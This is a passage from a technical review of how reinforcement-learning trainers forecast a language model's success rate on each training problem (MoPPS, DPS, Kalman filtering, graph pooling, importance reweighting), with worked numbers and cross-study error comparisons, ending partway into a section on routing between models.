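This bound is at least 1/2 even with unlimited rollouts and no change in the model. With eight rollouts and a discount of 0.5, it is 1.46, although two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Always forecasting 0.5 gives an error of at most 0.5, so the theorem guarantees less than this constant forecast does. Turning discounting off removes the 1/2, but the bound then grows by δ + η at every visit.

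The new mean is a weighted average of the old mean, the starting value and the latest result, with weights that add up to 1. Part of the problem is that the proof replaces each weight with a separate upper limit, and these limits add up to more than 1. With the true weights for a discount of 0.5, the bound would settle at 0.48 if the model didn't change. That is still hardly better than always forecasting 0.5, because the calculation assumes that the random error is as large as the tolerance allows, and in the same direction, at every visit. In practice these errors partly cancel, so the random error of 0.09 in the table above is a better guide.

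The theorem is also of little use for long gaps between visits to a problem, because its inequality covers only steps when the trainer visits the problem. Between visits, the error can grow by δ at each step, with no new result to correct it.

### What happens between visits

Two methods from 2026 update the forecast for every problem at every step, including problems the trainer leaves out. *Dynamics-Predictive Sampling for Active RL Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes the first, DPS, which uses a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of something that moves between a few states with a fixed probability for each move.

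DPS gives each problem one of three states: the model's rollouts are all wrong, mixed or all right. GRPO needs mixed groups of rollouts, so DPS forecasts the probability of a mixed group rather than the success rate, and picks the problems for which this probability is highest.

For every problem, DPS keeps nine counts, one for each possible move from one state to another. All start at 1, so each move from a given state has a probability of one third. A visit reveals the current state, and DPS adds to the counts for the moves that could have led there, in proportion to how likely each was. At every step, the counts also decay towards 1:

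new count = λ × old count + (1 − λ) × 1 + evidence from this step

DPS forecasts the next step by multiplying the probability of each current state by the probabilities of moving from it to each next state, then adding up the results for each next state. If the problem is not visited at that step, the forecast becomes the starting point for the following one.

Take two new problems and a discount of 0.5. One gives a mixed group at two steps in a row, and the other gives all wrong answers both times. The trainer then leaves both alone. These are the forecast probabilities of a mixed group:

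| Step being forecast | Mixed twice | All wrong twice |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the second visit | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| One step later | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Two steps later | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Many steps later | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Both forecasts drift back to one third, where they started. This allows DPS to return neglected problems to the batch without random draws. The model may have learned to solve some of the problems it used to fail, and DPS will select them again once no problems with better forecasts remain.

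Until then, DPS can concentrate on a small set of problems. It ranks a problem with a mixed group at the last step above one that the model has never tried, so it keeps picking that problem until the answers in its group are all correct or all incorrect. If such problems fill the batch, DPS can't pick any others until one of these drops out.

The discount here also applies at every step, not at every visit as in MoPPS. At 0.9 per step, a count loses 95% of its weight over a 29-step gap between visits. By then the forecast is so close to even that the next visit provides little information about how the problem moves between states. Five visits give at most four observed moves, which is little evidence for estimating a table with six free probabilities.

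Three states suit this limited evidence, but they make chance variation look like learning. If a problem's success rate stays at 0.1, a group of eight answers is mixed 57% of the time and all wrong 43% of the time. DPS would classify the problem as moving back and forth between states even though the model has not changed. It also treats one correct answer in eight the same as seven.

The other method, KGPS, tracks the success rate itself. *Kalman Meets Curriculum* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses a Kalman filter, a standard technique for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements. The filter keeps an estimate and a variance for each problem. The variance grows over time and shrinks with each measurement.

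KGPS works with the logit of the success rate, log(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value from minus to plus infinity. On this scale, a rise from 0.50 to 0.62 is as large as one from 0.05 to 0.08. At each training step, KGPS adds an amount Q to the variance of every problem:

Q = γ × the distance the model's parameters moved in the last update

The idea is that a larger update makes old results less reliable. If the trainer visits the problem, the estimate moves towards the logit of the measured success rate. The fraction of the distance it moves is

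gain = P / (P + R), with R = 1/(K p(1 − p))

where P is the variance of the old estimate and R is the variance of the measurement. KGPS calculates R from its old estimate of p, since the true value is unknown.

Suppose the old estimate is 0.30 and the model now solves the problem in six of eight attempts. If P is 1, the gain is 0.63 and the new estimate is 0.59. If P is only 0.2, because the problem was visited recently and the model has barely changed since, the gain is 0.25 and the new estimate is 0.41. MoPPS would make the same update in both cases.

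This describes the problem better than a fixed discount does, but the published equations are incomplete. The logit of zero is minus infinity and the logit of one is infinity, so the formula breaks down when all eight answers are wrong or all eight are right. Zhu and colleagues limit the success rate they use to calculate R, but their equations don't limit the measured rate, which any working version must do. Because groups with all answers right or all wrong are so common, the choice of limit affects a large share of the estimates.

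The variance may also grow very slowly. Zhu and colleagues use γ = 0.1 and a learning rate of one millionth. If each parameter of their 0.6-billion-parameter model moves by about the learning rate in a step, the total distance is about 0.024, and Q is about 0.0024. A hundred such steps would add 0.24 to a variance that starts at 1. One of their tables uses the square of the distance in the formula instead, which would make the growth about 40 times smaller.

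KGPS scores each problem by the average of p(1 − p) over the possible values of its success rate p, and selects the problems with the highest scores. Uncertainty raises the score when the estimated success rate is near 0 or 1 but lowers it when the estimate is near 0.5. Raising the variance from 0 to 4 increases the score from 0.02 to 0.05 for an estimate of 0.02, but reduces it from 0.25 to 0.15 for an estimate of 0.5. This contradicts the statement by Zhu and colleagues that uncertainty always raises the score, so that a neglected problem is eventually selected again.

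Uncertainty can also raise the score only by a limited amount. A problem with an estimate of 0.02 never scores above about 0.06, however large the variance becomes, so KGPS will never return to it if the pool contains enough problems with higher scores. The best estimate in KGPS does not change after the last visit, whereas a forecast in DPS drifts all the way back to its starting value.

### The first estimate

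A new problem has no past results, so MoPPS and DPS start with the same prior for every problem and begin updating it when the model first tries that problem. This requires no work before training, but early batches are hardly better than random ones.

KGPS begins with a warm-up in which the trainer visits every problem once, in random order. These rollouts also train the model, but the trainer can't select problems until the warm-up ends. With 7,500 problems and eight rollouts each, the warm-up uses 60,000 of the 296,000 rollouts in a run. A pool of 40,000 problems would need 320,000 rollouts, more than the entire run.

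Another option is to test the untrained model on every problem. Qu and colleagues tried this as an addition to MoPPS. It cost 60,000 extra rollouts on MATH, and they set the starting values to

a₀ = 1 + 3 × number correct

b₀ = 1 + 3 × number wrong

The factor of three makes eight attempts count as 24. A problem that the untrained model fails eight times starts with a = 1 and b = 25. The chance of drawing a number above 0.4 from this belief is about three in a million, compared with 1% if each failure counted once. On the weak evidence of eight failures, MoPPS would therefore almost never go back to such a problem while better ones were available, even if training had made it solvable.

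With discounting, the update would add (1 − λ)a₀ and (1 − λ)b₀ at every visit, so the estimate would keep moving back towards the starting values. At a discount of 0.5, the untrained model's results would always count as 24 rollouts, and the results from all later visits together would count as at most 16. Qu and colleagues avoided this by turning discounting off in that experiment, although the initial 24 rollouts then stay in the total for the whole run.

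*ThinkPrior* (September 2026) takes its starting estimates from another model's answers. This can save rollouts if those answers already exist, as they often do for public problem sets. The estimates should rank problems by difficulty fairly well, because problems that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others. The success rates themselves are less reliable, since the other model may be much stronger or weaker.

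The weight given to the other model's results therefore matters. Suppose that model solved six of eight attempts, and a trainer counts each one as half an attempt by the model in training. The belief starts at a = 4 and b = 2, with a mean of 0.67. If the model in training then solves two of eight, the mean falls to 0.43 without discounting, compared with 0.30 if the belief had started even. A poor first guess can still distort the estimate after the model in training has attempted the problem, though a smaller weight would reduce the distortion.

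### Learning from other problems

The model's results on one problem can also help predict its results on similar ones. If it has just learned to solve a dozen probability problems, its success rate on the next one has probably risen too. A method that uses this connection helps with both the cold start and outdated records.

Gao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Curriculum Learning for Efficient LLM Post-Training*, train a second language model to read a problem and predict the average reward of the first model's answers. This value model learns from the same rollouts as the first model. For each problem x in the batch, training reduces

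(V(x) − average reward of the rollouts)²

where V(x) is the prediction. The method, PCL, then uses V to choose problems of intermediate difficulty. It resembles the P(IK) training in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, except that the target keeps moving as the first model learns. PCL can forecast a problem on which it has no results, but the value model also has to learn the task from scratch, and running a second language model on many candidates takes much more computation than updating a table of counts.

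GPS, from *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), uses a much smaller predictor. It turns each problem into an embedding and combines that with z, a short list of numbers that describes the current state of training and is the same for all problems. One network estimates z from earlier results, and another predicts the success rate from the embedding and z.

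After each step, a third network infers z from the new results as well. GPS is then trained so that its predicted success rates match those results and the z inferred with them is close to the z forecast without them. The second objective trains GPS to predict how the model will change. To make a forecast, GPS draws several values of z and averages the predicted success rates.

GPS favours problems with predicted success rates near 0.5, but to keep each batch varied, it also adds a bonus for problems whose embeddings are far from each other and from those of the previous batch. This gives the language model more varied training and helps the predictor, which would otherwise learn from only a narrow part of the pool.

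The paper proves that using the results of all problems gives a lower expected squared error than using each problem's own results, provided that the other results contain additional information. The proof applies to the best possible predictor for each set of information, which can't get worse with more information because it can ignore what it doesn't need. A small network trained on a few thousand noisy results is not the best possible predictor and can easily do worse than a simple count. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that GPS is more accurate than MoPPS, which has to be tested by experiment.

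GPS might do worse on problems with many visits because its forecast depends only on the embedding and the shared z, so a problem's own results can affect the forecast only by changing the networks. If two problems have almost the same wording but the model always solves one and never the other, GPS will probably give them similar forecasts, while MoPPS would separate them after one visit.

### A graph of similar problems

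Liu and colleagues, in August 2026, combine pooled results with each problem's own record. Before training, they link problems that are similar and divide them into groups:

1. An embedding model turns each problem into a list of numbers, following an instruction to represent both its content and its difficulty.
2. Two problems get a link if each is among the other's 80 nearest neighbours and their similarity is positive.
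3. A clustering method divides the linked problems into 320 groups, which serve as starting points for 320 shared states.

Each state has one Beta belief about its success rate. Each problem has a probability of belonging to each state, and these probabilities change during training. They depend on the problem's original group, the states of its neighbours, and how well its latest rollouts fit each state's success rate. The rollouts also update each state's belief in proportion to the probability that the problem belongs to that state.

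For example, suppose a problem has a 70% probability of being in a state with a success rate of 0.6 and a 30% probability of being in one with a success rate of 0.2. The pooled forecast is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48. If the trainer has never visited the problem, this is the final forecast. If it has, the method averages the pooled forecast with the share of all earlier rollouts on that problem that were correct. With two correct out of eight, the result is (0.48 + 0.25)/2, or about 0.37.

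The pool in their main experiments had about 150,000 problems, an average of almost 470 per state, so even a small number of early visits gives every state some evidence. However, all problems in a state share one success rate. If the model always solves half of them and never solves the rest, the forecast is 0.5 for every problem. They would all look ideal for training, although none would produce a mixed group.

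A problem's own failures can move it to a harder state, but its neighbours often have more influence. Eight wrong answers favour a state with a success rate of 0.1 over one with a rate of 0.5 by about 4.7 on the method's logarithmic scale. A neighbour with a similarity of 0.8 adds 1.6 in favour of its own state, so three such neighbours slightly outweigh the eight failures. The method uses a problem's rollouts to update its state only at the step when they occur. At later steps, the state again depends on the original group and the neighbours, so the forecast keeps the individual results only through the average with the problem's own record.

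The approach depends on whether similar problems have similar success rates. Liu and colleagues tested the groups on MATH, where every problem has a subject and a difficulty level from 1 to 5. The groups matched the subjects moderately well, and within the same subject, difficulty differed between groups. This is encouraging, but the levels measure difficulty for people, which is only loosely related to a model's success.

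Unlike MoPPS on two of its three tasks, this method does not discount older results, so those from the first step count as much as those from the last in both the states and the individual records. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates may lag behind the model, but argue that the lag is similar for related problems and so affects their ranking less than their estimated probabilities. That should hold if the model improves at about the same rate on all of them. Liu and colleagues also tested a version that uses only recent results.

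Liu and colleagues prove that repeated updates at one training step never make the fit worse, and that the quality of the fit approaches a limit. This limit need not be the best possible fit, and even the best fit could give inaccurate forecasts if the assumptions about similar problems are wrong. The proof also applies only when the method updates problems one at a time. In practice, Liu and colleagues update them all at once because this is much faster. In their tests, the two versions gave success rates within 0.01 of each other.

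### Separating the model's skill from the problem's difficulty

*FADE* (November 2026) observes that the model's skill changes quickly during training, while the relative difficulty of the problems changes slowly. The item response formula, sigmoid(θ − z), separates skill (θ) from difficulty (z), so a trainer could keep each z almost fixed and update θ at every step. A single batch would then improve the forecasts for every problem in the pool.

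Suppose we estimate from the latest rollouts that θ has risen by 0.5. A success estimate of 0.05 then rises to 0.08, one of 0.30 to 0.41, and one of 0.50 to 0.62, without any new attempts at those problems. A batch of 2,048 rollouts is enough to measure such a shift to within about 0.05, if the difficulties are known and most success rates are in the middle range.

A single skill value, θ, can't represent uneven progress, however. If a model gets better at algebra but not at geometry, raising θ will make the geometry forecasts too high. Training may also help most on the problems the trainer samples most often, in which case results on those problems would overstate the improvement on the rest of the pool. Using a separate skill value for each subject would reduce the first error but leave fewer results for estimating each one.

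### Reweighting old answers

All these methods keep the scores from earlier rollouts and ignore the text. *DARE*, from May 2026, also uses the text. It gives an earlier answer more weight in the new estimate if the current model is more likely than the old one to write it.

The method rests on an exact formula, known as importance weighting. For an answer sampled from the old model, let r be 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The current success rate is the expected value of w × r, where

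w = probability of the answer under the current model / probability under the old model

For example, suppose the old model solved a problem in two of eight rollouts, and the current model is twice as likely to write each of those two answers. Each correct answer then counts twice, so the new estimate is (2 + 2)/8 = 0.5. The trainer must run the current model over the old answers to find how likely it is to write them, but this is much faster than generating new ones.

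Long answers make the weights unreliable. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so w is a product of one ratio per token, and small changes in the ratios can multiply into an enormous change in w. Suppose the logarithm of each ratio varies independently, with a standard deviation of 0.05. For answers of 500 tokens, a set of weighted answers gives an estimate about as precise as 29% as many fresh answers would. For answers of 4,000 tokens, the figure is about 0.005%. One or two answers then get nearly all the weight, so the estimate is mostly chance.

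Limiting the weights, or averaging the ratios over the tokens instead of multiplying them, makes the estimate steadier. But either change makes the formula inexact and moves the estimate back towards the old model's success rate. Choosing how much to limit the weights is therefore similar to choosing the discount in MoPPS.

Reweighting also can't account for successes missing from the old answers. If all eight were wrong, every r is zero, so the estimate is zero whatever the weights are. The model may since have learned to solve the problem, but the trainer can find out only from new attempts or results on other problems.

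## How accurate the estimates stay as the model changes

Estimates that stay fixed during training become less accurate as the model changes. Before training began, Qu and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B attempt every problem in the MATH training set eight times to estimate its success rate on each. They then compared a version of MoPPS that kept these initial estimates with one that updated a problem's estimate each time it came up in training. Over the run, the rank correlation between predicted and measured success fell for the fixed estimates and rose for the updated ones.

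The fall is also evidence that success rates improve unevenly across problems. If training had raised every success rate without changing their order, the fixed estimates would still rank the problems as accurately as before. Ties may account for part of the fall, since the model solves more problems on all eight attempts as it gets better.

MoPPS also ranked problems fairly well without any measurements before training. In mathematics, number puzzles and geometry, its rank correlation stayed above 0.5 and rose until it levelled off. Qu and colleagues calculated this correlation on the training batches, which MoPPS fills with problems it predicts the model will solve about half the time. Success rates probably vary less within these batches than across the whole pool, which lowers the correlation, so MoPPS may rank the whole pool more accurately.

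Rank correlations don't measure how far the forecasts are from the actual success rates, however.

### Missing records and outdated records

Liu and colleagues directly measured the errors of six methods during the same training runs, which made three passes through about 150,000 mathematics problems. At each comparison, they sampled eight new answers per problem to get the success rates that the methods had to predict.

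Two of the methods need extra rollouts, either once before training or again before every step. The other four are MoPPS, the value model PCL, the authors' own graph of similar problems, and VIP, which fits a small statistical predictor to recent rollouts. The table gives mean absolute errors and the extra computation in hours on an A100 graphics processor:

| Model and method | Early | Middle | Late | Whole run | GPU-hours |
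|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B: rollouts before every step | 0.063 | 0.054 | 0.049 | 0.055 | 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B: rollouts once, before training | 0.116 | 0.139 | 0.151 | 0.135 | 29.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B: graph | 0.290 | 0.133 | 0.123 | 0.183 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B: VIP | 0.373 | 0.094 | 0.084 | 0.184 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B: MoPPS | 0.373 | 0.149 | 0.118 | 0.214 | – |
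| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B: PCL | 0.404 | 0.336 | 0.328 | 0.356 | 7.36 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct: rollouts before every step | 0.044 | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.045 | 47.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct: rollouts once, before training | 0.116 | 0.141 | 0.154 | 0.137 | 33.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct: graph | 0.197 | 0.100 | 0.075 | 0.131 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct: VIP | 0.413 | 0.107 | 0.084 | 0.201 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct: MoPPS | 0.413 | 0.133 | 0.109 | 0.218 | – |
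| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct: PCL | 0.204 | 0.181 | 0.187 | 0.191 | 4.38 |

MoPPS and VIP have exactly the same error in the early stage, probably because no problem had come up twice yet, so both methods forecast 0.5 for everything. The early stage would then be the first pass through the data. The whole-run figures support this, because in 11 of the 12 rows they are within 0.001 of the plain average of the three stages.

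On Qwen, missing records increased error much more than outdated ones did. The estimates from the single measurement before training never changed, but their error rose by only 0.035 from the early stage to the late one. Over the whole run, their error was lower than that of any of the four low-compute methods in the table. MoPPS started with an error 0.257 higher than the single measurement's because it lacked records, and the early stage accounts for 58% of MoPPS's error over the run.

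In the late stage, MoPPS, VIP and the graph all had lower errors than the single measurement on both models. On Llama, the graph's error over the whole run was also slightly lower, at 0.131 against 0.137. A longer run would favour the methods that keep learning. If the errors on Qwen stayed at their late values, VIP's error over the whole run would fall below the single measurement's in the sixth pass, and MoPPS's would do so in the eleventh.

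Part of the early error comes from starting the estimates at 0.5. Before training, Llama solved 17.5% of the problems in MATH-500 and 3% of those in OlympiadBench, so 0.5 is far too high for most problems. If its average success rate on the training problems was 0.15, forecasting 0 for every problem would give an error of 0.15. That is lower than MoPPS's error over the whole run, but the forecast would be useless for choosing problems.

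Liu and colleagues agree that the model's average success rate would be a better starting point, but think measuring it repeatedly would take too much compute. It should take little compute, since one rollout on each of 500 random problems is enough to estimate an average of 0.15 to within about 0.03. Doing this 20 times during training would take 10,000 rollouts, less than 1% of the 1.5 million in their main experiments.

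### A correlation between batches

Liu and colleagues also report a "batch-level" correlation, with 256 problems per batch, as a measure of how well each method ranks problems:

| Method | Qwen, late | Qwen, whole run | Llama, late | Llama, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts before every step | 0.974 | 0.969 | 0.967 | 0.986 |
| Rollouts once, before training | 0.865 | 0.522 | 0.671 | 0.394 |
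| Graph | 0.943 | 0.836 | 0.913 | 0.776 |
| VIP | 0.885 | 0.423 | 0.880 | 0.717 |
| MoPPS | 0.929 | 0.754 | 0.869 | 0.606 |
| PCL | 0.474 | 0.281 | 0.525 | −0.231 |

The last row shows that this can't be an average of correlations within batches, because PCL's correlations on Llama were positive in all three stages (0.467, 0.404 and 0.525), yet the figure is −0.231. More likely, each batch counts as one point, and the correlation is between the batches' average forecasts and their average measured success rates. Liu and colleagues plot both averages over the run.

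On that reading, the whole-run figure reflects both whether batches with higher forecasts were easier within a stage and whether the forecasts followed the model's improvement across stages. On Llama, PCL roughly identified the easier batches within a stage, but its average forecast must have moved against the trend in accuracy. The single measurement can't follow that trend either, because its average forecast for a random batch stays about the same throughout training.

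Neither part measures how well a method ranks individual problems. A forecaster could get a perfect correlation by predicting each batch's average success rate for all 256 of its problems, without being able to rank any two problems within a batch.

This affects the choice between the standard graph method, which counts all earlier results equally, and the version that uses only a recent window of training steps:

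| Model | All results: error | Recent window: error | All results: correlation | Recent window: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.183 | 0.127 | 0.836 | 0.712 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.131 | 0.119 | 0.776 | 0.747 |

Liu and colleagues keep the standard version because its correlation is higher and schedulers depend mainly on ranking. But if the correlation compares batch averages, it provides little evidence about how well the standard version ranks individual problems, which is what a scheduler needs. The windowed version may rank them just as well, and on both models its error is lower than even the single measurement's.

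### Why another study found larger errors

*DARE*, by Zhou and colleagues, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Every earlier method tested had an error above 0.25, compared with about 0.17 between two fresh measurements. The methods' errors began to rise after roughly 40 training steps.

The figures of 0.25 and 0.17 seem to describe only problems that a method selected as having a success rate near 0.5. The detailed results give the average distance between those problems' measured success rates and 0.5. For a problem with a forecast of 0.5, this distance is the forecast error. The last column below is calculated from the distances, with random selection as 0% and selection by fresh rollouts as 100%:

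| How the method chose problems | Average distance from 0.5 | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.372 | 0% |
| The model's own stated forecast | 0.369 | 2% |
| Uncertainty in the first tokens of an answer | 0.312 | 29% |
| Earlier results, unweighted | 0.299 | 36% |
| MoPPS | 0.284 | 43% |
| Similarity to 256 freshly measured problems | 0.278 | 46% |
| Earlier results, reweighted by DARE | 0.189 | 90% |
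| Fresh rollouts | 0.169 | 100% |

The table itself shows that 0.17 can't be the noise floor for ordinary problems in this pool. With random selection, the squared distance from 0.5 averaged 0.1624. The average of p̂(1 − p̂), where p̂ is the measured success rate, was therefore 0.25 − 0.1624 = 0.0876. Correcting for eight rollouts gives 0.0876 × 8/7 = 0.100 as an estimate of the average of p(1 − p). Two sets of eight rollouts would then have an expected squared difference of

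2 × 0.100 / 8 = 0.025

The square root is 0.158, and the average absolute difference can't be larger than that. It is probably much smaller, because success rates in this pool are mostly close to 0 or 1.

A value of 0.17 makes sense for problems chosen because the model solved four of eight attempts. If success rates were evenly spread from 0 to 1 before that selection, the success rate over eight new attempts at such a problem would differ from 0.5 by 0.18 on average.

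The two studies' problem pools were similar in difficulty. Forecasting 0.5 for every problem gave an error of 0.373 in the early stage of Liu and colleagues' Qwen run and 0.372 on the randomly selected problems in *DARE*. The noise floors of 0.055 and 0.17 probably differ because the first covers all kinds of problems and the second covers those near 0.5. The errors reported for MoPPS, 0.12 in one study and 0.28 in the other, can therefore both be right.

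Errors on selected problems matter more for training. When the model never solves a problem, forecasting 0.02 instead of 0 does no harm, but forecasting 0.5 leads the trainer to waste a group of rollouts on it.

### What made the estimates worse

The set-up in *DARE* also put MoPPS at a disadvantage, because Zhou and colleagues scored the random draws it uses for selection instead of its best estimates. If success rates are evenly spread and a problem has had one visit with eight rollouts, the mean of MoPPS's belief about the success rate has a root-mean-square error of 0.13, compared with 0.18 for a random draw. MoPPS and VIP had identical early errors, which suggests that Liu and colleagues scored a fixed estimate, without this extra noise.

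Most problems in *DARE* also had no record for much of training. The pool had 35,512 problems, and each step used 512. Zhou and colleagues set MoPPS to give 30% of its selection probability to problems without a record. If that added about 154 new problems per step, 40 steps would have covered only about a sixth of the pool.

Problems without a record got a forecast of exactly 0.5, the value the selection rule favours most. The method that uses unweighted earlier results has the same weakness. Its observed average distance from 0.5 was 0.30, which could occur without any outdated results if 64% of the problems it selected had no record and the rest had fresh ones.

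DARE's method reweights old answers and was much more accurate than using unweighted results. For problems without a record, it also starts with a forecast based on similar problems instead of 0.5. Because the comparison changes both at once, it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from correcting for policy drift.

Another test gives some information about the reweighting itself. DARE calculates an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted answers that would be about as informative as the reweighted ones. If this number is too low, it uses the forecast from similar problems:

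| Minimum effective sample size, out of 8 | Problems using reweighted answers | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.1% | 0.219 |
| 2 | 95.0% | 0.201 |
| 3 | 88.7% | 0.189 |
| 4 | 76.4% | 0.219 |
| 5 | 46.2% | 0.250 |

Raising the minimum from 3 to 5 makes more problems use the forecast from similar problems and increases the error, so many of the reweighted estimates must have been better than that forecast. Zhou and colleagues chose the minimum of 3 using the same 200 problems on which they reported the error of 0.189, so the true error is probably slightly higher. The answers were also fairly short, averaging about 630 tokens on MATH-500, which makes the weights more reliable.

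Errors rose after 40 steps for all the earlier methods, including three that use the current model at every step, so outdated records can't fully explain the rise. One of the three asks the model for a forecast, another measures its uncertainty, and the third measures its success on 256 problems afresh. Part of the rise may come from success rates moving towards 0 and 1 as the model learns, which makes any forecast near 0.5 less accurate.

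Zhu and colleagues report an even larger error for MoPPS. With Qwen3-0.6B on MATH, the error stayed at about 0.40 throughout training, while their Kalman filter's error was substantially lower. They attribute MoPPS's error to wide beliefs and random draws early in training, and later to a discount that doesn't depend on how much the model has changed.

This explanation doesn't fit a flat line very well. Error from a lack of records should fall over time and error from drift should rise, so the two would have to cancel out throughout. An error of 0.40 is also very large, since random guesses between 0 and 1 would have an average error of 0.33 if success rates were evenly spread. The result is evidence that their filter beat their version of MoPPS, but weak evidence about how quickly records go out of date.

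### How much changes between visits

The studies also differ in how often a problem comes up. With random selection, the average gap between visits would be:

| Study and problems | Problems in the pool | Problems per step | Steps between visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues, geometry | 2,101 | 512 | 4 |
| Qu and colleagues, number puzzles | 2,000 | 256 | 8 |
| Qu and colleagues, MATH | 7,500 | 256 | 29 |
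| Zhou and colleagues, mathematics | 35,512 | 512 | 69 |
| Liu and colleagues, mathematics | about 150,000 | 256 | 586 |

This helps explain why MoPPS improved during training in Qu and colleagues' experiments but not in *DARE*. Qu and colleagues soon had several results for each problem, whereas in *DARE* errors were already rising before the average problem would have come up once.

But in the study by Liu and colleagues, the errors fell even when the gaps were longest. By the late stage, the average record was hundreds of steps old, yet MoPPS had an error of only 0.118 on Qwen. The model seems to have changed little by then, since the error of the single measurement rose by only 0.012 between the middle and late stages. How much success rates change between visits therefore matters more than how many steps pass.

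When a success rate p is measured from eight rollouts, the typical sampling error is 0.18 at p = 0.5 and 0.08 at p = 0.05. Drift becomes the larger source of error roughly when the success rate has moved by more than that, so a smaller change is enough at p = 0.05. Small changes also matter most to a trainer at such low success rates.

Qu and colleagues varied the discount in MoPPS on number puzzles. Without any discount, old results stayed in the estimate and the rank correlation was lower. When they used only the latest eight rollouts, the estimates became unstable.

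Old results seem to make the estimates less accurate. The windowed version of the graph method ignores them, which reduced the error by 31% on Qwen but by only 9% on Llama. That difference is plausible because Qwen improved more. In the main experiments by Liu and colleagues, Qwen's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 39.3% to between 59.7% and 74.7%, depending on the training method, while Llama's rose from 17.5% to between 23.9% and 32.6%.

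### Forecasts that rely on other problems

Using results from similar problems helps most when a problem has no past results of its own. In the early stage, the graph method had an error of 0.290 on Qwen and 0.197 on Llama, compared with 0.373 and 0.413 for MoPPS. In the late stage, the two methods had about the same error on Qwen, but the graph method still had a lower error on Llama.

These gains depend on the embedding that decides which problems count as similar. Liu and colleagues tested several versions over the whole run:

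| Source of the forecasts | Error, Qwen | Error, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Graph, larger embedding model shortened to 1,024 numbers | 0.179 | 0.121 |
| Graph, standard embedding | 0.183 | 0.131 |
| Graph, standard embedding without the instruction to represent difficulty | 0.309 | 0.302 |
| Graph, MiniLM, an older general-purpose embedding | 0.326 | 0.304 |
| MoPPS, no information from other problems | 0.214 | 0.218 |

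With a poor embedding, the graph did much worse than MoPPS, which treats every problem separately. When a problem has a record, half of the graph's forecast for it comes from its group, so a group of problems that merely look alike can spoil an otherwise good estimate. The sensitivity to one line of instruction is also risky, because a trainer who doesn't measure fresh success rates may not notice that the embedding is unsuitable.

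PCL's value model also learns from other problems, but it was the least accurate method on Qwen. Its early error of 0.404 was larger than the error of always forecasting 0.5, which was 0.373. It did better on Llama, perhaps because low forecasts are usually right for a weak model.

The methods ranked similarly on programming problems. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on 511 problems from LiveCodeBench, and the graph had an error of 0.176, compared with 0.197 for VIP, 0.224 for MoPPS and 0.402 for PCL. They didn't compare these methods with a single round of measurement before training, which would have taken only about 4,000 rollouts and might again have been hard to beat early in the run.

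The method in *DARE* that compares problems with 256 freshly measured ones is similar to a probe. A small network reads the hidden states of a separate, frozen model and uses the fresh results to estimate how well the current model is doing. If a probe instead read the trained model's own activations, its weights could go out of date even for problems whose success rate has stayed the same, because training changes the activations too. The method in *DARE* avoids this problem because the frozen model's hidden states don't change. It still wasn't accurate, achieving less than half of the possible improvement over random selection.

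### Problems that selection leaves out

When a trainer uses forecasts to choose which problems the model attempts, it can check only the forecasts for the problems it chooses. It selects problems with forecasts near 0.5 and soon finds the mistakes among them, but it leaves out problems with forecasts near 0 or 1, where a mistake can last for the rest of the run.

In the GPS paper, Qu and colleagues argue that methods that keep a separate record for each problem are reliable only for problems that come up often. Other problems have outdated estimates or none, and this gets worse as the pool grows. Forecasts also became less accurate when Qu and colleagues changed the target success rate in MoPPS from 0.5 to 0.3 or 0.7, and more of the selected problems had all wrong or all right answers.

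The published tests may miss many of these errors. The rank correlations for MoPPS and the errors reported by Zhu and colleagues come from problems in the training batches, so they leave out problems the methods passed over. Liu and colleagues avoided this by comparing the methods on ordinary GRPO runs, in which every problem seems to have come up in each pass. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also gives each method more complete records than it would have if it chose the problems itself.

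Regularly measuring a random sample of the pool, whether or not the trainer selects those problems, would reveal the neglected errors. With 500 problems and eight rollouts each, one check would take 4,000 rollouts, about as many as two training steps in the MATH experiments by Qu and colleagues. The trainer would have to keep these results out of the estimator's records, because otherwise the sampled problems would have better forecasts than the rest of the pool.

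## What prediction saves in routing, sampling and training

An inaccurate forecast can still lead to the right decision. If a system switches to a stronger model whenever the cheap one has less than a 50% chance of success, forecasts of 60% and 95% lead to the same choice. Even an accurate forecast doesn't help if the stronger model fails on the same problems as the cheap one. Trials of forecasts in use therefore provide different evidence from AUROCs and mean errors, because they measure how many problems a system solves, and at what cost, when forecasts guide its choices. The most informative trials compare the system with the best simple rule that needs no forecasts, such as always using the same model.

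### Choosing between models

Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to choose among five options for each mathematics problem: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and GPT-OSS-20B at low, medium or high effort. Each option has its own probe, which estimates the probability p̂ᵢ that a majority vote of five answers will be correct. The router picks the option with the highest value of

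p̂ᵢ − λĉᵢ

where ĉᵢ is the option's average cost on the training problems, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and λ sets how much the router cares about cost. With λ = 0.1, an option at the top of the cost scale must be 10 percentage points more likely to succeed than one at the bottom. The table gives results for the 5,000 MATH test problems, at the prices of a commercial hosting company:

| Choice of model | Accuracy | Cost |
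|---|---|---|
| Always Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 82.7% | $3.28 |
| Always GPT-OSS-20B low | 86.6% | $4.00 |
| Always GPT-OSS-20B medium | 91.4% | $11.78 |
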